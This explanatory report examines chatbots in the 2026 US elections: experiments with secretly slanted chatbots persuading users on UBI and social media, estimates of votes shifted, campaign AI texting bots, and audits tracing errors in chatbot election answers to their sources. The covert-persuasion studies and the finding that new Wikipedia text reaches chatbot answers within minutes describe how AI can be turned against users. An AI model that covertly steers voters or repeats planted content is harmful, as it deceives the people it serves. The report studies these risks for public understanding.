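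Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who answered the final survey, the share who had seen the chatbot argue its side was 51 percentage points higher with the secret instruction. If the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07 SD, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. More exposure also didn't seem to increase persuasion. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to argue its side. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded.

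This may be partly because people quickly forget a passing remark. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The timing of these openings wasn't randomly assigned, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers. But this evidence is about what participants said they would do. Their actual use did not clearly fall, since they sent about as many messages as the other groups during the eight weeks.

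### When the topic does come up

A side experiment on the same platform tested a secret instruction on a topic that people did discuss. In July, before the UBI experiment began, the researchers randomly gave participants one of two versions of the chatbot. If social media came up, one version argued that it benefits mental health and steered its web searches towards supporting evidence, while the other presented both sides. The researchers then paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media.

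People who had the one-sided version were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media afterwards than people who had the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, which was not distinguishable from zero. The initial effect was five times that of the covert UBI campaign and about half that of the overt conversation.

This shows that a chatbot can hide its purpose and still persuade. The failure of UBI persuasion may have had causes besides the topic rarely coming up, since the social media chatbot could also argue at length and choose one-sided sources. The researchers had not registered the side experiment in advance, and social media is not an election issue in the way a candidate is. But the side experiment is closer than the main one to an important case in which a voter asks about a candidate and gets a slanted answer without knowing it.

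### The arithmetic for a million voters

A rough estimate of the effect on an election needs four numbers:

votes gained = voters × share reached × effect among those reached × share of the effect that lasts − votes the other side gains in the same way

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote, and chatbots argue for candidate B in conversations with 100,000 of them, or 10%. If the conversations raise B's support among them by 4 percentage points, B gains 4,000 votes at first. If 40% of the effect lasts until election day, 1,600 remain. Now suppose other chatbots argue for candidate A with 60,000 voters, and are just as persuasive. A gains 60,000 × 0.04 × 0.40 = 960 votes, which leaves B with a net gain of 640.

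If all 640 people would otherwise have voted for A, the margin changes by 1,280 votes, because each of them takes a vote from A and gives one to B. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, it changes by 640. Even the larger change would reverse the result only if the margin were less than about 0.13 percentage points.

The inputs vary a great deal with the kind of contest. The next table uses effects from the survey experiments, which were about 2 points for the US presidential candidates, about 4 for the Canadian and Polish ones, and 21 for UBI, treated here as a ballot measure. A third of the effect is assumed to last in the American case, as in the follow-up to the US experiment, and 40% in the others, close to what British researchers found after a month. The table leaves out the other side's efforts.

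| Contest | Share reached | Effect among those reached (pp) | Share that lasts | Votes gained per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two very well-known candidates | 10% | 2 | 33% | about 670 |
| National candidates on whom voters are more open | 10% | 4 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Ballot measure on an unfamiliar policy | 10% | 21 | 40% | 8,400 |
| The same ballot measure, with fewer voters reached | 1% | 21 | 40% | 840 |

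These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 10% matches the share of adults who told AP-NORC in September that they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. But most of those people use ordinary chatbots, which their providers instruct to be balanced. The share who talk with a chatbot arguing for one side is probably much smaller, and nobody has measured it. This share is the most uncertain number in the calculation, and changing it from 10% to 1% cuts the result by nine-tenths. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the reach of online content in general varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more.

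The covert result from the UBI experiment needs a different calculation because it is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people whose chatbot never mentioned UBI. Suppose 300,000 of the million voters regularly use one provider's chatbot, and the provider secretly instructs it to favour one side of a ballot measure. If the effect is 1 percentage point, that side gains 300,000 × 0.01 = 3,000 votes. Multiplying this by the 44% who saw the chatbot argue its side would give 1,320, which is too low because the average already includes the people who didn't see it do so.

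An estimate that includes exposure explicitly has to start from the effect on the people reached, which is about 2 points (1 ÷ 0.51). Multiplying 300,000 × 0.51 × 0.02 again gives about 3,000 votes. The confidence interval for the covert effect translates to a range from 4,800 votes lost to 11,100 gained, so the experiment can't rule out either no effect or one large enough to decide a close vote. The result already includes any fading during the eight weeks, so it needs a further reduction only if the persuasion stops some time before the election.

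Opposing effects are harder to estimate. A rival campaign may use the same methods, chatbots from different providers may lean in different directions, and voters also hear from friends and the news. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect depends on what the conversation replaces. If a voter asks a chatbot about a tax measure instead of reading a newspaper that would have made the same case, the chatbot changes very little. Survey experiments can't measure this because they normally compare a persuasive chat with one about an unrelated topic.

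### How often voters raise the election themselves

More people bring up an election than UBI, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with Claude in one week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues in a broad sense, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only about 25 conversations.

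Election-related use rose sharply as the 2026 midterms approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% in the weeks before that year's presidential vote. The 2024 figure covers all of Anthropic's products, including those for software developers, and several weeks instead of one day, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of the growth.

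Elections seem to cause such conversations. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the research group Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Politics made up about half a percent of all conversations under the group's narrower definition, so political advice came to roughly 0.015% of the total, close to Anthropic's figure for September.

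AP-NORC's 21% of adults and Anthropic's 0.51% of conversations are compatible, because a small share of conversations can involve many voters. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot in the autumn and uses one to go through the ballot, that is only 0.5% of their conversations, but it may cover every contest. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.7%) concerned the midterms in August and September, before most people had a ballot to fill in. That is nearly one for every two participants, though the exact share of participants who had such a conversation is unknown because some had several.

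### Does the field experiment apply to candidates?

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to be even less effective in a prominent election than on UBI. People have firmer opinions about well-known candidates, and those who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, which makes their views the hardest to change. This reasoning is convincing for a presidential or Senate race, and it is consistent with the small effects in the US experiment on Harris and Trump.

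This argument is much less convincing for lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in these contests. Even a very engaged voter may know nothing about two candidates for a county judgeship. When that voter asks which one to choose, the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening or limit itself to a sentence or two, the two obstacles that made covert persuasion weak in the UBI experiment. The side experiment and the overt conversation are therefore a better guide here than the 1-point effect, although neither involved candidates.

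The experiment's estimate could also be too high, because participants had a financial reason to talk with the chatbot often and the researchers changed the platform to encourage conversations about the economy, so exposure was probably higher than in ordinary use. It could be too low because a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of only changing the system prompt, and because participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how long either the covert or the overt effect on UBI attitudes lasted.

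### What happened when voters used ordinary chatbots

No study in this field has secretly slanted a chatbot's answers to voters' own questions about real candidates. The closest evidence from an actual election is self-reported and comes from Britain. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the UK AI Security Institute's survey of 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 40% felt that this had influenced their intention to vote, and 79% of that group said it had encouraged them. Since 13% of eligible voters used chatbots this way, about 4% of the electorate would say that a chatbot had encouraged them to vote, and about 1% that it had discouraged them.

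Those percentages don't measure chatbots' effect on turnout, because people are poor judges of what influenced them, many users would have voted anyway, and the survey had no comparison group. About half of the users also thought chatbots had affected their political perspective, more often in a liberal than a conservative direction. A survey can't show whether the chatbots leaned liberal or users with liberal views were more open to what they read.

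In the experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, people learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Researching an issue also increased their agreement with progressive statements, by almost the same amount with both tools. Measuring only the chatbot users would have suggested that chatbots in particular push people to the left.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told some versions of GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side, and others to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed how far people came to believe true claims and reject false ones. This seems to conflict with the side experiment on social media. The most likely explanation is that the British trial mainly measured belief in specific facts, whereas a chatbot can shift someone's opinion by selecting true facts that favour one side. The trial is good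 evidence that such chatbots don't necessarily leave people misinformed, but weaker evidence that they can't persuade people.

American experiments have found similar effects on learning. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help before asking them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users.

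Two experiments from the 2024 US election come closer to the voting decision. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. The voters used these to learn about real ballot measures on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Chatbot users did 18% better on detailed questions and were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. This somewhat eases the worry that chatbots make voters feel better informed than they are, at least when the chatbot draws on a reliable source. A week later, without access to either tool, the two groups were equally knowledgeable. After the election, the researchers found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on how they had voted on the measures. But the estimates for vote choice were imprecise, so they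 don't rule out a modest effect.

In the other experiment, 2,474 voters in California and Texas used either whatever source they preferred or an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia. Stanford Impact Labs reports that people with the AI guide became more likely to say they would vote and chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. So some of them probably chose a different candidate than they would have without the guide, although it did not argue for anyone.

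## Judging campaigns' own chatbots and AI text messages

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms sent out text messages and had an AI system answer the replies. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against the Republican congressman Riley Moore in West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centers that local people don't support. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that he adopted the technology anyway, as another way to make people feel heard, and that this was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

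### How a campaign's texting bot works

Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how Convos, one of the companies selling these systems, sets one up. The client supplies the candidate's biography, policies and events, which Convos loads into its system. Voters on the client's list then get a "starter text". Tom Carroll, the chief executive, told NPR that Convos advises campaigns to keep this short, with an introduction and a question. If the voter replies, the AI answers within 30 seconds, in any language, and the voter can text the same number again for the rest of the campaign. According to Campaigns & Elections, the AI sends the starter text, but the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases.

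The bot runs on the same kind of language model as Claude or ChatGPT, but the campaign writes the system prompt, so it can tell the bot to argue for the candidate. The campaign also chooses who gets the texts, and it starts the conversation, so its bot can raise the election in the first sentence, though with people who didn't ask to hear from it. In the UBI experiment, the covert chatbot had to wait until a user raised a suitable subject, and often none came up.

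Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that, unlike ChatGPT, the Convos bot relies only on material from the client (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). That should keep it from repeating whatever is on the web, but a voter who asks about the opponent gets the client's version. OpenAI bans public-facing campaign chatbots on its models, though vendors can build them on other models.

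Campaigns use the bots to collect opinions, answer questions and sometimes change minds. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often, according to Deseret News (2026). Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting company Vector Political, told NPR that campaigns had never before listened to voters on this scale. But the people who answer a campaign's text are a small and unusual group, so their complaints represent voters less well than a poll would.

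### How many voters replied

The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it considered undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the bot helped. Taylor's campaign distanced itself from the effort, saying it couldn't control outside groups.

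Vector Political's figures are similar. By July it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Santalucia also gave a reply rate of 5 to 10%, which looks inconsistent, but both could be true if each person received several texts or if the company doesn't count short replies, such as a request to stop, as conversations. Of those who reply, 10 to 20% exchange ten or more texts, or about 0.5 to 2% of everyone contacted.

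Nobody has published a total for how many campaigns used these tools across the whole election. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that number by July. Akillion, another vendor, also had many political clients. Many clients prefer to stay anonymous, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

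Republicans seem to be ahead in using AI generally. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), by Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, puts their lead at about 20 percentage points. But most of that use is for behind-the-scenes tasks such as drafting fundraising appeals and analysing data, so the figure doesn't show which party texts more voters with bots. Parsi and Defend Our Courts were both on the Democratic side.

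These reply rates are the main reason to be careful with the results of controlled experiments. The median participant in the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues wrote 68 words over seven turns. Perhaps one recipient in a hundred engages that much with a campaign's texts. AI may also lose its advantage over human persuaders when its messages are short. That advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as coached debaters. A texting bot can still answer quickly, and it costs far less than a team of expert debaters, but it can fit far fewer facts and arguments into its messages.

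### How people judge AI outreach

The other 99% may still form an opinion of a campaign that sends a bot to talk to them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied these opinions in an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom.

Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then read a short description of outreach by a campaign whose position on that issue differed from theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the person would talk with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade. About 450 people in each country read each of the four versions. Participants then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

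The table shows how much each detail changed the average rating. The persuasion columns compare persuading with informing, and the AI columns compare a chatbot with a human. In the last three rows, a higher number is worse for the campaign.

| Rating (1–7) | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
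| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to the person's freedom of opinion | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Most of these penalties are moderate. In the United States, using AI lowered acceptability by about 0.4 SD. The penalties for trying to persuade people and for using AI seem to have different causes. Trying to persuade people mainly makes them feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion, which psychologists call reactance. Using AI adds much less to that feeling than it does to agreement that this "is not how campaigns should operate", which suggests that people object to a machine doing the job at all.

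Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no support in either country for their prediction that people would object to AI more when it tried to persuade. In Britain, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped, with AI worsening people's view of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the aim was to inform but only 0.33 when it was to persuade. So a campaign can't avoid the AI penalty by limiting its bot to neutral information. Outreach that was both persuasive and AI-run still got the worst ratings overall.

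Using AI had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, which was low (averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, below the midpoint of 4). A campaign could therefore switch from volunteers to a bot, see the same reply rate and conclude that voters didn't mind, even while its reputation suffered. Some people may prefer the bot. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk with AI. This fits Convos's claim that some voters have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI, though its evidence is anecdotal.

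The study probably overstates the persuasion penalty for an ordinary campaign text. Participants had just been thinking about an issue they cared about deeply, and the campaign opposed their position on it. A voter with no opinion about two judges has less reason to feel threatened. The researchers expect the AI penalty to depend less on the importance of the issue, but they tested neither this nor outreach from a campaign the person agrees with. Participants also read a description and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, whereas many people delete a campaign text without reading it.

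### Gains among those who reply, losses among those who don't

By a rough calculation for Wisconsin, even a small backlash could cancel the votes gained from the texts. Suppose all 10,000 people who responded had a real conversation, and it raised support for Taylor among them by 4 percentage points, or 400 votes. That increase is roughly half the gap in voting intentions between people who talked to opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland. About 1,090,000 people received a text and did not respond. If the text lost Taylor the vote of one in 2,700 of them, the gain would disappear.

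No one has measured whether such a loss occurred. People who give a less favourable rating in a survey don't necessarily change their vote, and much of the annoyance would come from any campaign text, whether a person or AI wrote it. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed". A fair test of AI texts would therefore compare them with ordinary texts as well as with no text.

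An unanswered text can also raise turnout. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms, in which ordinary texts from the nonprofit Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The same effect in Wisconsin would have brought out about 2,750 more voters, far more than the 400 votes from conversations. But undecided voters may choose either candidate, and if 55% of the extra voters had backed Taylor, the margin would have grown by only about 275 votes.

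### Checking a campaign's claims

Disclosure is the easiest thing to check, because it should be in the first message. The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant", which is clear enough for most people but doesn't mention AI. According to Campaigns & Elections, Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI but leaves the decision to them. A few states require disclosure by law. An observer should also check whether the message names the organisation paying for it and makes clear that the bot is meant to help one side, because a voter who knows the sender is a machine can still mistake it for a neutral information service.

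A campaign chatbot's accuracy is harder to check than an advertisement's, since each conversation is private and different. Journalists and election monitors can text the bot themselves, asking the same questions several times in different words. Questions about the opponent's record and about how to vote are the most useful, because errors there do the most harm. The chatbots in experiments by Lin and colleagues made inaccurate claims even though they had been told to be truthful, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a texting company for progressive groups, warns that users can also lead a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Rifkin's company competes with the AI vendors, but the risk is real, and a campaign that takes it seriously should keep complete transcripts and let outsiders examine a random sample.

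A reply rate means little unless the campaign explains what it counts. The useful figures are how many different people were contacted, how many replied with something other than a request to stop, and how many exchanged several messages. The share who opted out is also useful, as an early sign of annoyance.

None of these figures shows whether the programme worked, because people who reply differ from those who don't. If 80% of repliers vote and only 50% of the others do, the most likely explanation is that keen voters are more willing to discuss an election. The campaign needs a control group, which it can create by randomly leaving some people off the list before the first text goes out. It should then compare everyone it texted, including those who never replied, with everyone it left out. A third group that gets ordinary texts from volunteers would show how much the AI adds.

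In the Vote.org experiment, some messages urged people to vote early, and more of them did. But turnout in that group did not rise, because people who would have voted anyway just voted sooner. Without a control group, a campaign could easily have mistaken the increase in early votes for success.

With turnout near 50%, a campaign running such a test would need roughly 630,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 percentage points, or somewhat fewer if it adjusts for who voted in the past. The Wisconsin list was almost large enough. A candidate for Congress usually can't run a test of this size alone, but a vendor with 50 clients could combine their results.

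Public voter files record who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can use them to measure turnout but not persuasion. To measure persuasion, they can survey the texted and untexted groups just before the election, without mentioning the texts. Some people won't answer, and the bot may affect who does. A more reliable method is to text voters in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results there with those in the other precincts. This requires many precincts, but it measures the effect on actual votes, including any the campaign lost by annoying people.

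## Tracing the sources and errors in chatbots' election answers

A campaign chooses the material its own chatbot uses, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude search the web, so they may base an answer on a page that no campaign wrote and few people have read. During the 2026 elections, several groups of researchers and journalists asked these chatbots large numbers of voters' questions and checked the answers. The share of wrong or outdated answers ranged from zero to more than a third, depending largely on the questions and how the groups counted errors.

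### How to audit a chatbot's answers

An audit starts with a fixed list of questions that voters ask. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that wrote its own questions with advice from current and former election officials.

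The list needs both narrow and broad questions. Utah requires mail voters to write four identification digits on the ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to other questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those mentioned the signature check.

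The auditor then asks each question about many places, because deadlines, districts and candidates differ. The auditor starts a new conversation each time so that earlier questions can't affect the answer.

Repeating the questions over days or weeks is also important. A chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a row, because it picks words partly at random, and its answers can drift over a campaign. Fortune (2025) describes a study of about 16 million answers from the 2024 election season. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent", while Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers couldn't tell whether news events caused these shifts, but they would not have seen them by testing for only a single week.

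Small samples give only rough error rates. If 14 of 100 answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21%. With 400 answers and the same error rate, the interval narrows to about 11% to 17%. Asking one question 400 times is much less useful than asking 400 different ones, because the repeated answers will often contain the same mistake.

For each answer, the auditor records the full text, the time, the chatbot's version, whether it searched the web, and every link. The auditor also needs a copy of each linked page, because the page's owner may change it before anyone checks.

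The correct answers should come from election offices, statutes and court rulings, and the researchers should write them down before they read the chatbots' replies. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted replies about voting rules into four main groups:

- **Complete:** accurate, specific and clear.
- **Incomplete:** right on the main point, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or get turned away.
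- **Outdated:** dates from an earlier election, or an old rule presented as current.
- **Inaccurate:** any other contradiction of the official record, including an invented requirement or deadline.

A language model first flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then chose the category.

The last step is to look for each false statement on the pages the chatbot cited. If one of them contains it, the auditor should find out where that page got it. If the owner corrects the page, the auditor can ask the chatbot the question again. An error that disappears from the answer very probably came from that page. If no cited page contains the statement, it may have come from the model's training text or from a page the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite, or the model may have garbled correct information.

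### The Washington Post's voter guides

The Washington Post ran the geographically broadest test, with help from the data firm Promptwatch. For one address in each of about 3,100 counties, it asked chatbots for a guide to the November 2026 election that listed every race and what the candidates said about the biggest issues. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) names six providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity.

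*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed "more than 3,000" guides, whereas six for every county would make about 18,600. Each chatbot therefore probably covered only some of the counties in that analysis, and small differences between chatbots could come from the addresses they happened to get.

Every voter had a House race on the ballot, so the congressional district is easy to check. The chatbots left it out of 48% of their guides. They gave the wrong district in 22% of the guides that named one, which is about 11% of all guides, and the correct district in about 41% of all guides.

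Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. An error rate is therefore misleading without the share of questions that a chatbot answered. A missing district is a smaller problem than a wrong one, because a voter who gets no answer knows to look it up, while a voter given the wrong district may compare candidates who aren't on their ballot.

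Some guides had mistakes that are hard to blame on a confusing map. ChatGPT included a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Wyoming, Claude presented Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. AI Mode put an address in Maryland's 4th district into the 5th and said Steny Hoyer was defending the seat, although he had announced his retirement in January.

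The guides typically included a warning that they might be wrong or referred voters to a state lookup tool. But the warning or referral often came at the bottom, after hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect detail. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships for voting information did not prevent the errors.

### Following an error back to its source

In one of the clearest cases, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia. It cited myvotega.com, which had made the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, told the Post "I'm just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited the site while it was still a small test version. The site is the likely cause of the error, since ChatGPT cited it and the mistakes match. Cronin has since corrected the page, so asking ChatGPT again would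 be a further check.

A similar error came from the Ballot Brief, a website built with AI by Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and Rumble. Ezrick used AI agents to collect information from the web on thousands of candidates. The site's profile of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio credited him with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this in an answer. The site had also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. Ezrick made several changes after the Post described its findings.

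In these cases, AI wrote or helped write a page that another AI then used as a source. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources chatbots cited in answers about politics, health and the environment.

An error in a chatbot's answer can begin somewhere other than the page it cites, as Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) shows. On October 20, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. The nonprofit searched the 151,872 answers it had collected since July and found Wedgewood's numbers in 869 of them (about 0.6%), covering 15 of the 63 races in its audit. None of the citations it recorded led to Wedgewood's own website. The chatbots had taken the numbers from sites that collect polls, including 270toWin (cited in 481 of the 869 answers), Pollsmax (465) and RealClearPolling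 (261).

Checking whether the cited page supported the answer would not have exposed the problem, because the number was in the table. The auditor also had to check who had conducted the poll. Professional poll trackers had missed the fraud too, and The New York Times was among those that had used Wedgewood's numbers. Trackers can remove a bad poll from their averages, but that doesn't correct the answers voters have already received. None of the answers that the nonprofit reviewed from the Georgia races contained any doubts about the pollster.

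Some errors don't come from unreliable websites. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file can confirm after Election Day that it is theirs. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the time limit as five business days in at least one answer. That was the old rule for elections with a federal race, but a temporary law changed the limit to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. The 2026 deadline was Sunday, November 8, but a voter who relied on the wrong answer might have waited until Tuesday, November 10. Because nearly all the models made this mistake, the researchers attribute it to a lack of current information that is easy to find.

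### Why chatbots cite little-known websites

In the Post's first round of tests, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Ezrick's own records show more than 680,000 references from Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days. Chatbots also regularly cited two similar sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. All three are tiny operations that depend on AI to gather and summarize their data.

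One probable reason is that these sites have a profile for each candidate, with the name and positions in one place. The Post asked for every race and the candidates' positions. An official candidate list usually leaves out the positions, and a newspaper's coverage may be spread over dozens of articles. For a minor local race, a site with candidate profiles may also be almost the only source.

Jacob Loukota, the founder of Smarter.Vote, thinks chatbots cite the site because it cites its own sources. By his count, AI bots have cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of human visitors. His explanation is plausible, but nobody in these audits tested it by removing the citations from some pages and comparing the results.

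Better-known sites can also be unavailable to chatbots. Ballotpedia, an established election encyclopedia with about 90 people working on it, was blocking ChatGPT until October. Two researchers who had led analytics for Harris's 2024 campaign discovered the block, and Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, attributed it to faulty security settings. The block could help explain ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief. Copilot's use was more than three times as high, which the block could help explain only if the same settings also kept out Microsoft's software.

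Other sites choose how much of their content AI companies can read. The New York Times reports that a February analysis by Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that AI tools could read far-right sites and those with "very low" factual reliability more easily than centre-left or highly factual outlets. Dewey has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps clients make their websites accessible to chatbots, but anyone can check a site's access settings.

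### How sources vary with the question

The Ballot Brief's share applies to requests for a whole voter guide. Chatbots use other sources for other questions, as the next table shows. Gardner's figures come from Innovating for the Public Good's audit of seven AI services, which Dewey's digital arm carried out.

| Audit | Questions | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states | Government 60%, civic nonprofits 25% |
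| de la Fuente and colleagues | False or misleading claims about elections | News media 40% |
| States United Democracy Center | Voting rules and lists of candidates | State and local government 41.5%, nonprofits 23.6%, Wikipedia 12.3% |
| Gardner | Candidates and voting in 63 close races | Local and regional news 17%, national news 10.8%, social media 6%, campaign websites 4.6% |
| Gardner | Attacks on Democratic candidates | Local news 31%, partisan outlets 8.3%, reference sites 4% |

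Chatbots draw mainly on official sources when asked how to vote, but rely on them much less when asked whom to vote for, where a campaign has the most to gain from influencing the answer. The last row covers only attacks on Democrats, so it can't show whether chatbots use the same kinds of sources for attacks on Republicans.

More citations don't make an answer more accurate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did best in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, though Gemini cited three times as many sources as GPT-5.5. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's. Having no citations is a much better warning sign. Only a third of answers without any were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web.

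### How quickly the sources change

After sending its results to OpenAI, the Post ran a second round of tests and found that the Ballot Brief's share of ChatGPT's answers had fallen from 22% to 4%. OpenAI said it acts to improve its models' responses when it learns of problems. But Ballotpedia lifted its block at about the same time, so the drop may be partly due to a better source becoming available. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides.

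Claude changed in the opposite direction, relying on established nonprofit voter guides in the first round but often linking to the Ballot Brief in the second. Anthropic did not explain why. The two rounds were only weeks apart, so an auditor can't assume that a source missing from a chatbot's answers in September will still be missing in October.

A single page can affect answers much faster. In a test, Caucus AI found that new Wikipedia content reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. It concluded that candidates could insert information about themselves "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching".

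The speed matters because chatbots rely heavily on Wikipedia for questions about who is running. States United Democracy Center counted an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links per ChatGPT answer about candidates for governor. New text can reach an answer in 12 minutes, but a campaign would also need it to stay on the page until voters ask. Wikipedia's editors can remove an addition as quickly as someone can make it, and they probably watch a Senate candidate's page more closely than a county judge's.

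### Why audits find such different error rates

The audits differ so much in method that their results can't form a league table or a trend.

| Audit | Date | Questions | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | Google AI 6.9%, ChatGPT 8.2% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Voting rules and candidates, three states | 0% |
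| Demos | Before the May 2026 election | Scotland's parliamentary election | More than a third |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules, ten states, in English | 12% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Autumn 2026 | Congressional district for an address | 22% of those that named one |

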